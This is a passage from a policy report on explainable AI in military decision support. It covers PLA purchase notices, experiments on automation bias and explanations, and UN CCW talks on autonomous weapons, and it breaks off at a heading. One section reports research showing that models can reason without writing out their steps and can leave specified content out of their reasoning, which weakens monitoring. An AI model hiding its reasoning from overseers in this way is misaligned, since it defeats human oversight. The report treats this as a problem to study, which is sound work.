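The PLA sets exact performance requirements in some purchase requests. In requests for surveillance cameras, it specified an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million and up to 97 percent accuracy in identifying a face photographed from the side. In another request, it specified real-time tracking of at least 350 vehicles at once. The PLA could also specify what share of a recognition system's mistakes officers must catch, but the study reports no such requirement.

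Many notices required suppliers to finish within three to six months of signing a contract. Budgets were mostly small, and Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA was trying out prototypes and may have had low expectations for each one. In six months, a supplier can add a heatmap to a recognition system but has little time to test whether it helps officers. The PLA could reasonably postpone such a test until a prototype proved worth keeping. It might also drop prototypes because officers could not understand their advice, but the notices do not record which projects worked or which ones units adopted.

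### How much the missing requirement shows

A few requests in the study come close to asking for explanations. One type was for displays of network traffic so that human operators could spot anomalies or make better-informed decisions about security. These displays would give operators evidence they could check, but about the network rather than a model's reasoning.

Another PLA request was for a system that scores people as security risks by the number or severity of the dangerous websites they have registered on. Because the PLA specified these factors in advance, an investigator could trace a high score to particular websites. This makes the system fairly easy to explain, although the reported text does not mention explanation. A neural network that scored people on thousands of details of their online behavior would be harder to explain.

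Probasco and colleagues studied which capabilities the PLA wants. They described themes and quoted examples but did not count requests by technique or military task, because some notices give too little detail and others combine several tasks. Such counting can be difficult. When an earlier CSET study sorted 343 PLA contracts into seven kinds of application, a research assistant disagreed with the classifications half of the time on a first check, according to CSET's *IBM Watson Leaves China in Defeat* (2021).

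Probasco and colleagues also did not count features such as explanations. If one notice in 50 had required them, a report organized by military task could easily have left out those roughly 180 documents. A requirement that appeared in most requests for decision support would be much harder to overlook. Bresnick, one of the three researchers, had already documented Chinese complaints about black-box systems, so he would probably have noticed such a requirement. The report also urges Washington to discuss the responsible use of decision-support software with Beijing, and a common Chinese requirement for explanations would have been highly relevant to that advice. The PLA therefore probably did not routinely require explanations in its public notices, though some notices may well have done so.

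Outsiders would find it hard to check whether the notices ask for explainable systems. The notices are no longer online, and the researchers do not cite individual documents because of their sensitivity, though they invite readers to contact them about sources. Anyone with the Chinese texts could search them for 可解释 ("explainable") in an afternoon. Searching the machine translations would be less reliable, because they may render the word as "interpretable".

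The lack of a reported requirement for human approval means less than the lack of one for explanations. Decision-support software leaves the decision to a person by definition, and the PLA may regulate who approves a strike through its command rules instead of its software contracts. These reasons apply less to the request to control more than 80 airborne systems at once, because one officer could hardly approve every movement. The designer would have to decide which actions the software takes alone and which it refers to a person. The study does not report whether the PLA gave bidders any instructions on this.

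### Terms in individual notices

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a PLA university, publishes some of its purchase requirements in Chinese. Five examples from 2022 to 2026 show the kinds of terms it sets for software and computing equipment. They concern teaching, training and general computing. Probasco and colleagues largely left education and training out of their analysis, so the five documents add to their account of PLA purchasing, but they don't reliably indicate what a command post would require.

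The purchase document that comes closest to asking for explainability is for a room where deep-learning software analyzes how students run, jump and clear obstacles. NUDT's *需求参数公示* ("Public Notice of Required Parameters," 2025) lists video replay, a display of the body's skeleton and data reports among the system's main functions. These are meant to help students and coaches "clearly understand" training results (清晰了解训练效果). If the software warned that a student's landing risked a knee injury, a coach could replay the jump and check the angle of the knee.

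This would be explainability in the ordinary sense, because the coach could see the evidence and disagree. The supplier must deliver the displays, so the buyer could presumably reject a system without them. But the description of these functions includes no measure of whether coaches understand the results, so a supplier could satisfy it with a skeleton display that nobody finds helpful. A PLA buyer has at least addressed users' understanding in a purchase document for AI, although the stakes are minor injuries such as sprained ankles.

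NUDT's *软件开发服务采购项目需求参数公示* (2025), a notice for the purchase of custom teaching and data analysis software, sets firmer requirements for records. The supplier must hand over all source code, design documents, system test reports and user manuals, which the university will own. The notice marks this term with a star, which in Chinese tenders usually means that bidders must accept it. The requirement supports traceability. However, a neural network's source code shows how the program learns and computes without showing why it labeled a particular truck a launcher.

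The same notice shows why public documents are an incomplete guide to contracts. Programmers must follow a uniform set of coding rules, but the winning supplier receives the details only after signing a confidentiality agreement. The university also reserves the right to change some data requirements during the project. If a PLA buyer keeps the coding rules for a teaching platform out of the public notice, a buyer of targeting software could do the same with its rules on explanations.

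A more recent purchase leaves more control with the supplier. In June 2026 the university sought an AI teaching system with automated grading and a study assistant. NUDT's *比价文件* (2026), a price-comparison document, leaves the rights to the platform's code, algorithms and general-purpose models with the supplier or other rights holders. The university keeps its course materials and data, and the supplier may not train models on them for other purposes without permission. These terms protect the university's data, but owning the data does not give it access to the algorithm that graded a student's paper. The difference from the custom software purchase is understandable, since a company is unlikely to give up a general-purpose model for one teaching contract. But the more the PLA relies on commercial models, the more often it will have to negotiate access to information it would once have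 owned.

### Standards, tests and "controllable" equipment

Chinese national military standards, which carry the prefix GJB, can become binding on a supplier when a purchase notice cites them. NUDT's *需求参数公示* (2024) requires the supplier to follow GJB/Z 102A-2012, a guide to designing safe military software, in planning measures such as backup components, fault recovery and continued operation at reduced capacity. These measures help when a server crashes or too many people log in. They would not detect the mistake if a recognizer confidently labeled a logging truck a launcher, because the software would still be running.

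The university also required the software to load static pages within one second, produce statistical results within five and support at least 1,000 simultaneous users, all on hardware in the university's test environment. Because the university could check these limits itself, they look much more like conditions of acceptance than the sports notice's promise of clear understanding does.

One citation of a 2012 guide does not show that the PLA lacks newer standards for AI. Chinese experts complained about missing standards between 2020 and 2022, and the PLA may have written some since. It could also test weapons under rules that never appear in a software notice. The university's documents do show that the PLA can make technical rules binding by naming a standard or a figure that the supplier has to meet.

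The purchase documents also show that the word "controllable" can be misleading. In 2022 the university bought 20 servers for running AI models and a platform for developing them. It required the servers to be "independently controllable" (自主可控) and to appear on approved lists of military or government products (NUDT, 2022). The phrase refers to control over the supply of technology, so that a foreign government cannot cut it off or tamper with it. Bresnick's journal authors used controllability in a different sense, and worried that an AI system might behave in ways its operators could not stop. A server can meet the purchasing requirement even if the model it runs is unpredictable.

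Even that requirement had an exception, since the approved lists applied to the servers but not to the cards inside them that run AI models. The exception may reflect China's dependence on foreign chips for advanced AI, which Bresnick describes in an article for CEPA, a policy institute in Washington. Probasco and colleagues also found PLA requests for chips from the US companies Nvidia and AMD. A shortage of suitable chips may force a Chinese buyer to accept a smaller model, which could limit performance, and could leave less computing power for generating explanations.

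### Trustworthy output and explainable air combat

Chinese researchers use 可信 ("trustworthy") for qualities that have little to do with whether a person understands a system. *面向舰载航空枢纽作业解析的领域大模型构建方法* describes software, built around a specialized language model, that extracts information from accounts of aircraft-carrier operations. Its developers trained a small model to imitate a larger one that runs in the cloud. Other parts of the system compare the small model's answers with a knowledge base and past cases, then correct any that conflict with the evidence or have an inconsistent structure.

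The method raised the average score of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, from 13.3 to 18.4, which the developers describe as comparable to human experts. They call the result "trustworthy structured input" (可信结构化输入) for software that will schedule flights and detect conflicts. In this case, another program has to rely on the output. Evidence checks could also help a person, for example if the screen showed which past case had led the system to change a landing time. But if a purchase notice required only "trustworthy" (可信) output, an accurate and consistent system could satisfy it without giving an officer any explanation to read.

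Researchers in Xi'an, in northwestern China, are building an air-combat system that can tell humans how it reached its decisions during a battle, according to Chen's 2024 South China Morning Post article, *Breaking the black box*. Chen presents this as solving a problem that has troubled both the Chinese and American militaries, because pilots will have to work closely with AI and sometimes trust it with their lives.

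That conclusion goes further than a newspaper account of a research system can support. Chen writes that the system shares the "motives" behind its moves, but a program trained on simulated fights may produce a plausible motive that played no part in its decision. Researchers could test this in a simulator. If the system explains a sharp turn by citing an enemy aircraft close behind, they could move the enemy farther away and see whether the system still turns. Explanations that passed many such tests would help engineers find bad tactics. They might also help pilots, though probably before or after a flight, since pilots have no time to read during a dogfight.

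The drone research by Xiong and colleagues, which estimates how much each input contributed to a maneuver, is similar work and shows more clearly what such an explanation might contain. Neither project is publicly known to have led to a purchase. A purchase notice that required a supplier to show pilots the reasons for a drone's maneuvers would be good evidence of a move from research to procurement. An acceptance test that a drone could fail because its explanations were false would be stronger evidence.

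### The battalion command assistant

A command assistant from NUDT appears to be closer to use, but reports differ on how close. Bo Huang's team described it on March 12, 2026 in the journal *Command Control and Simulation*, according to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026). The assistant combines language models with live battlefield data to pick out the most urgent information from incoming reports and show commanders what they still don't know.

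The researchers tested it in a simulated beach landing against five military experts with an average of 12 years' service. CW Pakistan, a technology news site, reports that the assistant let the command team act 43 percent faster than before and recalled vital data with more than 90 percent accuracy under electronic jamming. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* instead reports that the AI made decisions 43 percent faster than experienced commanders and was over 90 percent accurate at identifying relevant information.

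These differences affect what the test shows. A team that works faster with an assistant is using decision support, but software could replace commanders if it makes decisions faster than they do. Recalling a report correctly is also easier than judging which reports matter. Both outlets give second-hand accounts. The test also had only five experts, so one unusually slow person could change the comparison considerably.

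Neither account mentions an explanation feature or a measure of trust calibration. The speed figure could be misleading, because a team can save time by checking less. To check, the researchers could plant a false report that the enemy had abandoned a bridge and compare how often teams noticed it with and without the assistant. The list of missing information may be the assistant's most useful safeguard. A commander who sees that no drone has looked at the bridge for two hours has a reason to wait, even without knowing how the model ranked the reports.

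The two outlets also disagree about the system's status. CW Pakistan reports in its headline that China has deployed it, and describes it as embedded in a command platform that can support battalion operations. The Defense Post describes it as being tested in simulations. CW Pakistan's report does not establish that the PLA has fielded or bought the system, because engineers can install an assistant in a command platform long before any battalion uses it. The PLA might adopt it without an open tender, since the developers work at a PLA university.

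Reports of other Chinese systems leave similar gaps. In August 2026 China unveiled an "intelligent strike planning system" that helps commanders and pilots prioritize targets, according to Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. According to Defense One (2025), Chinese military commentators say another model, Tianji, can take in live data from conflicts such as the war in Ukraine. The article warns that the PLA's success with such tools will depend on its ability to validate them under real conditions. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from NBR, an American research institute on Asia, concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces. An unveiling or a journal article shows that a system exists in some form, but only a contract or an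 acceptance record could show whether the PLA required it to be explainable.

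## Do explanations help operators know when to trust an AI recommendation?

Explanations improve people's judgment of AI advice in some experiments, make no difference in others and sometimes lead people to accept more of the AI's mistakes. They tend to help when they reveal a system's weaknesses or make users check its answers. Most of the evidence comes from civilians doing civilian tasks, and experiments that test explanations with soldiers are hard to find in either the United States or China. Buyers therefore have little reason to assume that officers will catch more errors just because a contract requires the AI to be "explainable".

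### Faithful and persuasive explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model produced its output. It is persuasive if it makes people more likely to accept the output, whether or not it is right. Suppose the recognizer in the launcher case labeled the vehicle a launcher because of the sandy track beneath it. A faithful heatmap would highlight the sand, giving the officer good grounds to reject the label. A heatmap that highlighted the tube above the cab would be more convincing and hide the mistake. Because faithful explanations can make a system look worse, a vendor may prefer persuasive ones.

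Engineers can test a heatmap by covering the part of the image it highlights. If they blank out the tube and the recognizer's score for "launcher" barely drops, the tube probably did not produce the label. The test is imperfect because a vehicle with a gray square above its cab looks unlike anything in the training images, which alone may lower the score. Engineers can partly correct for this by also covering random patches of the same size and comparing the drops in score.

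Language models that state their own reasons are harder to test, because a model can write a sensible justification for almost any recommendation. Suppose a model recommends a target with the explanation that "the vehicle stands near a known missile unit". Engineers could move the missile unit 50 kilometers away in the input data and ask again. If the recommendation stays the same, the stated reason may not have mattered, or other evidence may have been enough on its own. Engineers could also add an irrelevant note that another analyst has already approved the target. If the model then recommends attacks more often but never mentions the note, its written reasons leave out an influence that the operator would want to know about.

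Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but it is becoming less safe to treat this text as a record of how they reached the answer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing out any working, math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could manage only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

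These tests show that a model can do a lot of work that never appears in its text. A two-sentence justification on an officer's screen could be accurate but omit most of what led to the recommendation. The tests used math problems and explicit instructions, so they don't show how often a model would give misleading reasons for recommending a target.

Interpretability researchers try to avoid this problem by studying a model's internal activity directly. For years Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team has shifted toward research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities now include detecting misaligned behavior that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behavior.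 The team considers it more urgent to improve tools for monitoring internal activity because it is concerned that written reasoning will reveal less of how models reach their answers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding models in detail. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a forum post, summarizes evidence from the company Goodfire that most neurons in the models it studied have a single identifiable role. The post praises the work but notes that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the techniques apply to those labs' unpublished designs. Even if they do, a list of active neurons would help an engineer much more than an officer with a few seconds to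 decide.

For now, no vendor can credibly promise a complete explanation of why a frontier model recommended a target. A contract can still require tests with altered inputs, because the buyer can run them without access to the model's internals.

### How higher accuracy can hide more wrongful approvals

An explanation that passes such tests may still not help the officer, and a simple measure of success can hide the harm done by one that fails them. Suppose an officer reviews 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, the officer accepts 64 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. The officer also rejects the other 12 wrong ones, so 76 decisions are correct.

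The vendor then adds fluent, persuasive explanations. The officer now accepts 76 right recommendations and 16 wrong ones, and makes 80 correct decisions. Average accuracy has risen from 76 to 80 percent, but the officer accepts twice as many wrong recommendations as before. The table adds two more invented cases for comparison.

| Case | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
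|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 64 | 8 | 76 |
| Persuasive explanations | 76 | 16 | 80 |
| Officer approves everything unread | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Explanations that expose errors | 62 | 2 | 80 |

Three of the four cases have the same accuracy, although wrongful approvals range from 2 to 20. An officer who never looked at the screen would pass an acceptance test that required 80 percent accuracy.

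The measure fails because it gives an attack on a logging truck the same weight as a missed launcher. The persuasive explanations lead the officer to approve 12 more correct targets and 8 more wrong ones. They are an improvement only if a wrong approval is less than 1.5 times as bad as a missed target (12 divided by 8). The crew of a ship under missile attack might accept that tradeoff because one missed missile could sink the ship, but a commander choosing targets on a road that civilians use should not.

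The officer has also become worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. The explanations have mostly made the officer more willing to accept both. Without explanations, the officer accepted 80 percent of the right recommendations and 40 percent of the wrong ones, a gap of 40 points. With explanations, the officer accepts 95 percent of the right ones and 80 percent of the wrong ones, a gap of 15 points.

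### What happens when people see explanations

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the best-known effort to find out whether explanations help users. Its explainable AI program, which ended in 2021, paid research teams to build explainable systems and test them on people. One aim of such research, in words that Wood quotes, is to let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their AI partners. In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning and other participants in the program reported that users preferred systems with explanations, but that the explanations improved performance only when a task was hard enough for users to need help. The effort of interpreting them could also make performance worse. The program predates today's language models, but it still matters that users can like explanations that don't help them.

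Later research suggests that people's trust in an AI system can conflict with how well they perform when using it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, cites an experiment in which people treated explanations as "a general signal of competence" and did not judge each one by its content. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. The critique also cites a study of brain-scan diagnosis in which detailed, fluent reasons from GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations. An officer who finds a display reassuring may also defer to a wrong recommendation.

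Many earlier studies would have missed this effect. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much of the research tested whether explanations increase trust, perceived usefulness or satisfaction. If a recognizer is wrong on half of its images, an explanation that increases trust would probably worsen trust calibration.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, cites earlier work in which explanations helped most when they showed where and why the AI might fail. In the launcher case, the screen might warn that the recognizer's training data included only six images of vehicles under trees. This wouldn't explain the "launcher" label, but it would give the officer a reason to look again.

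Asking users to do some of the reasoning may also help. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of supporting people in high-stakes decisions. Written explanations produced only a small, statistically insignificant change in how well people matched their reliance to the AI's accuracy, but questions from the AI made them significantly better at following it when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong. A targeting display could ask the officer "What else could this object be?" before accepting an approval. However, the questions take time, and after a hundred of them an officer might answer without thinking.

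The timing of explanations also affects how well they work. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested supporting explanations that appeared only when a user's trust in the AI was low. They reduced under-reliance, the rejection of good advice, by 13 to 31 percent and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10 to 19 percent. Constant explanations were less useful, and in one task they made under-reliance worse when trust was low. The researchers suspect that users had seen too many misleading explanations and stopped believing them. Because supporting explanations mainly address the rejection of good advice, a buyer of AI for targeting would also need to know whether they lead officers to approve more wrong targets.

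### Automation bias in military tasks

Experiments with military tasks have mostly studied automation bias (too little checking of a machine's advice) and have left explanations out. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft as belonging to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

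Horowitz and Kahn found that people with some background in AI were the most likely to change their answers on an AI's advice. The estimated probability of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. They attribute this to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to trust AI but not enough to see its limits. If they are right, a short introductory course could make some officers more prone to automation bias.

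However, the curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of the people who switched were right to give up a wrong answer, so more switching does not always mean more bias. Few people were at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, where participants could have checked the answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. In rounds where the advice was wrong,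 the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and AI background.

The public got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, little better than guessing between two options, while the cadets got 77 percent right. People who are guessing have a good reason to take advice, so the adjustment for practice scores matters. The difference between the groups remained after the adjustment, which supports the conclusion that cadets were less prone to automation bias. As Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, this does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were also volunteers taking a 12-minute survey, without the stress or consequences of combat.

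Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures probably overstate distrust of AI. The study's design would give 236 cadets about 520 easier rounds with AI advice, and the researchers counted 516, so the count seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a cadet's correct answer. A cadet who kept that answer would have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

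How buyers describe a system to their officers may also affect whether the officers follow its advice. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of advice as extensively tested, while the public hardly responded to the description. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that cadets respond to evidence of reliability. But the researchers had randomized the accuracy of the advice, so the "extensively tested" source was no more accurate than the other. The cadets were right to care about testing, but a false claim of testing would have misled them more than civilians.

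Both experiments may understate the problem in real operations, because participants answered before they saw the AI's advice, while an officer in a command post usually sees the AI's label first. The AI in the experiments was also wrong about half the time, whereas earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems. An officer who has seen a system identify 200 vehicles correctly in a row may barely check the next one.

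Comparable public evidence about the PLA is lacking. The Chinese participants in Horowitz and Kahn's survey were urban civilians, and the main results do not separate them from other participants. *Explainability Research on Intelligent Decision-making from the Perspective of Human-computer Interaction* (Wu, Liu and Leng, 2025), a civilian literature review from Wuhan University, recommends that designers evaluate explanations and test their effects on users. The review shows that Chinese academics are aware of the problem, but it includes no experiment.

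### Do troops need reasons or practice?

Wood argues that troops need practice with an AI system more than explanations of it, and compares a person in charge of an opaque system to the handler of a combat assault dog. The handler can't ask the dog for its reasons but knows from experience when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may understand dogs in general much better but be worse at predicting what this dog will do.

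In Wood's view, explanations could even weaken such teams, because commanders might assume that anyone who can read the explanations can run the system, or that training on one recognizer is enough to operate another. An explanation short enough to read in combat will leave out many of the factors behind a decision. Only someone who knows the system well is likely to notice when an explanation looks wrong, so explanations may be least useful to the inexperienced officers who seem to need them most.

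Wood's main historical example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Wood attributes the disaster to failures of teamwork and quotes another scholar who blamed overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system. Kahn and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. Scholars still disagree about whether the crew trusted the system too much or too little, so a requirement that operators "trust" their AI systems is too vague to be useful unless it specifies which mistakes operators should catch.

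The comparison with dogs has limits. A handler works with one animal that changes slowly, but a software update can change every copy of a recognizer at once, and the Pentagon now wants new models within 30 days of their release. People also learn less from practice about rare mistakes than about common ones. An officer might use the recognizer for a year without seeing it mistake a crane for a launcher, then see that mistake for the first time in combat.

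Investigators and commanders also need explanations that practice with a system alone cannot give them. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that making AI more capable must not make it harder to scrutinize. AISI likewise treats understanding an incident afterward as part of oversight. Lindsey reports that investigations of misbehaving AI often depend on finding out what the model was "thinking" or which features of the situation drove its decision.

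After a strike on a logging truck, for example, records could show which version of the recognizer was running and who approved the target, but they might not show whether the recognizer had responded to the truck's tube-shaped load or to the sandy track. If the sand caused the error, the commander should stop using the recognizer on all sandy tracks, including those in valleys where it has performed well so far. If the load caused it, the restriction should cover trucks that carry pipes or logs. Officers who had practiced with the recognizer in one valley could not tell from that experience which had caused the error.

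This reply is mostly compatible with Wood's argument, since Wood accepts that explanations help designers and troubleshooters. The disagreement is over commanders. They don't need a reason for each label during a battle, but they do need to know why a system fails before they decide where to use it next. A buyer could therefore require tools that give engineers and investigators faithful explanations to study without time pressure, and separately require time for officers to practice on the version they will use in the field.

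### What a buyer could measure

If the buyer also wants explanations on the officer's screen, a test can show whether they improve decisions. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of explanations for drone intrusion-detection software, uses measures that would suit such a test. The researchers recorded each operator's decision before and after seeing the AI's advice, to measure how often operators who were initially wrong switched to correct advice and how often those who were initially right kept their decision despite wrong advice. The study treats a fall in the second rate as a warning of over-reliance.

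For the launcher recognizer, testers might find that officers keep their initial answer in 45 out of 50 such cases when they see only a label, but in 35 out of 50 when they also see a heatmap. The buyer should then reject the heatmap, even if officers say they like it. Asking officers for an initial answer may itself make them more careful, so some trials should show the label first, as a real command post would, and count how many wrong recommendations the officers approve.

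A military buyer could write a limit on wrongful approvals into the contract, then choose the display with which officers accept the most correct targets within that limit. In the invented example, a limit of 8 wrongful approvals out of 20 would rule out the persuasive explanations, despite their higher average accuracy, but allow the explanations that expose errors. Without a separate check on missed targets, however, an officer could meet the limit by rejecting every recommendation.

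Testers could also show some officers a false explanation, such as a heatmap taken from a different image. If these officers approve as many wrong targets as officers who see the real heatmap, the real one is not helping them catch mistakes. If both groups approve more wrong targets than officers who see no heatmap at all, seeing any heatmap is probably making them too confident.

The test needs enough wrong recommendations to give a reliable result. If officers catch 60 percent of the recognizer's mistakes, a test with 20 independent mistakes would estimate that share with a margin of error of about 21 points. With 100 mistakes, the margin falls to about 10 points. A recognizer that is right 95 percent of the time would need about 2,000 ordinary images to make 100 mistakes, so testers would have to seek out difficult cases, such as logging trucks in snow. They could reuse these images after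 each model update, as long as the vendor had never seen them.

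## What have the two countries argued about explainability in the UN weapons talks?

In September 2026 the United States and China both objected to a clause in a UN text that would have asked states to make autonomous weapons explainable. The Chinese delegation cited national sovereignty, and the American delegation argued that the law of war contains no general duty to understand a weapon. The states then adopted a report without the clause. The report would not have been legally binding even with the clause, and it does not cover most decision-support systems. The dispute therefore matters mainly as evidence of what each government is willing to promise other countries.

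### The expert group and its scope

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary devices. Experts began meeting informally in 2014, and in 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which they have reconvened every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Any state or organization may attend, but only treaty members can vote, Just Security notes. The group works by consensus, so any one member can block a text.

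From 2024 to 2026, the group's task was to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" on these weapons (United Nations, 2025). Its mandate left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gathered proposals in a "rolling text", a set of draft elements that changed as the talks went on.

The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as one that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". The officer's approval in the launcher case is such an intervention, so the talks do not cover a recognizer that only advises the officer.

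They might cover an armed drone that carries the recognizer. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded on September 4, 2026, the group's understanding that the description depends on what a system "is capable of", not on the purpose of its design. A drone that can attack alone would fit the description even if an officer always approved its targets. The Pentagon's directive is narrower here, because its exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how a weapon is "intended to function".

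SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, reports that most states wanted to drop the word "lethal" during the 2025 sessions, but that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it. Dropping the word would have broadened the subject of the talks.

### The clause in the drafts

An early rolling text called on states to ensure that the effects of these weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". Human Rights Watch quoted this wording in a statement to the group. The text specified who should receive the explanation, which the Pentagon's directive does not do. But it applied "explainable" to the weapon's effects, and it is unclear whether explaining what a weapon hit would include explaining why it selected that target.

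The December 2025 version replaced all four adjectives with a provision that the effects be "adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use". A commander can anticipate and control effects without knowing how a model works, for example by confining a drone to one valley for 20 minutes. The draft listed such limits on area, duration and types of target. It also kept several duties related to an operator's understanding, including testing, training, "understandable human-machine interfaces" and measures against automation bias.

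According to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, the chair said the changes to this part of the draft were meant to streamline it and avoid duplication. Some participants noticed at once that the language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. Acheson does not name any state that asked for its removal. Human Rights Watch asked the group to restore the whole clause, arguing that human control would not be meaningful without these properties. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also linked these properties to users' understanding of a weapon in *Box IV* (2026), its statement to the March session.

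The requirements returned in paragraph 39(c) of the July 2026 draft report. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the paragraph as imposing "requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability" on how the weapons operate. The ICRC urged states to keep the paragraph, arguing that it helped put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks and a separate ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit.

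By the final session, which opened on August 31, the chair had reworded the clause and renumbered it 40(c). The new version required a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to work predictably and reliably, and the weapon's functioning and effects to be "predictable, explainable and traceable". The chair had removed the qualifier "adequate" because some delegations found it ambiguous. The parts of the new version that delegations quoted do not include the phrase about the people responsible for a weapon's use. If that phrase was dropped, the clause did not settle who had to be able to understand the weapon.

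### What other states argued

The group debated the clause on September 2. The record is the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript produced by speech-recognition software. More than a dozen states supported keeping the explainability requirement, some with a qualifier. Five states objected to it as drafted: the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel. The table lists the views of some participants other than the United States and China. The British statement comes from the afternoon session, which has a separate United Nations transcript.

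| State | Request | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Define the terms before including them | It is unclear what they mean or how states would apply them |
| India | Work on "predictable" and "reliable", but not accept "explainable" and "traceable" as drafted | The last two are not terms of the law of war, and designers would not know what they require |
| Israel | Require only "sufficiently" predictable and reliable functions | The other terms set no precise standard and have no clear link to the law |
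| Turkey | Restore "adequately" | Nobody can guarantee that a learning system is absolutely predictable |
| France | Add "adequately" | Total explainability may be impossible or unnecessary |
| United Kingdom | Require explainability to the people who decide on a system's development and use | Traceability is closely related to explainability, so one term would be clearer |
| Pakistan | Keep all four properties | Each is necessary for judgment before an attack or for accountability after it |

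The complaint about undefined terms has some merit. NIST and other official and academic sources define explainability and traceability differently, and a tester can't apply a word that has no agreed meaning. But this calls for defining the terms, as Russia offered to do, and doesn't necessarily justify deleting them. Norway's delegate pointed out that the group was only proposing elements for later negotiators to develop and that paragraph 40 used non-binding language.

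The British proposal would have been the most useful to the officer in the launcher case. It called for a system's "performance, behaviour and outputs" to be explainable to the people making decisions. A label on a screen is an output, and an officer who approves an attack is making a decision about the system's use. A general account of how the weapon works could have satisfied most other versions of the clause.

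Pakistan's delegate gave the fullest legal argument for the clause. The delegate argued that someone has to judge before an attack whether it will be lawful, which is possible only if they can foresee what the weapon will do (predictability) and the weapon does it consistently (reliability). After an attack, investigators can hold someone to account only if they can establish what happened and why, which requires traceability and explainability. Brazil's delegate grouped the four terms the same way.

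This argument is stronger for the first two properties than for explainability. A commander who has watched a weapon perform in 500 realistic trials may be able to foresee its effects without knowing its reasons, as in Wood's example of the anti-radiation missile. The case for explainability therefore depends more on investigations. Italy's delegate added that people who understand how a system reaches a result can find and correct its biases. India was willing to accept only predictability and reliability, which the legal argument supports better, but this would have left out the properties that investigators need most.

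Researchers from Utrecht University suggested writing the substance of the four terms into other paragraphs of the draft, in case states couldn't agree on the words. They found that the draft already covered predictability, reliability and explainability to some extent. Traceability was the least developed, so they proposed that states "retain records such as operational logs" sufficient to review how a weapon had functioned. A program office could copy that requirement into a contract almost unchanged, but it would have to define "traceable" before using that word instead.

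### The American position

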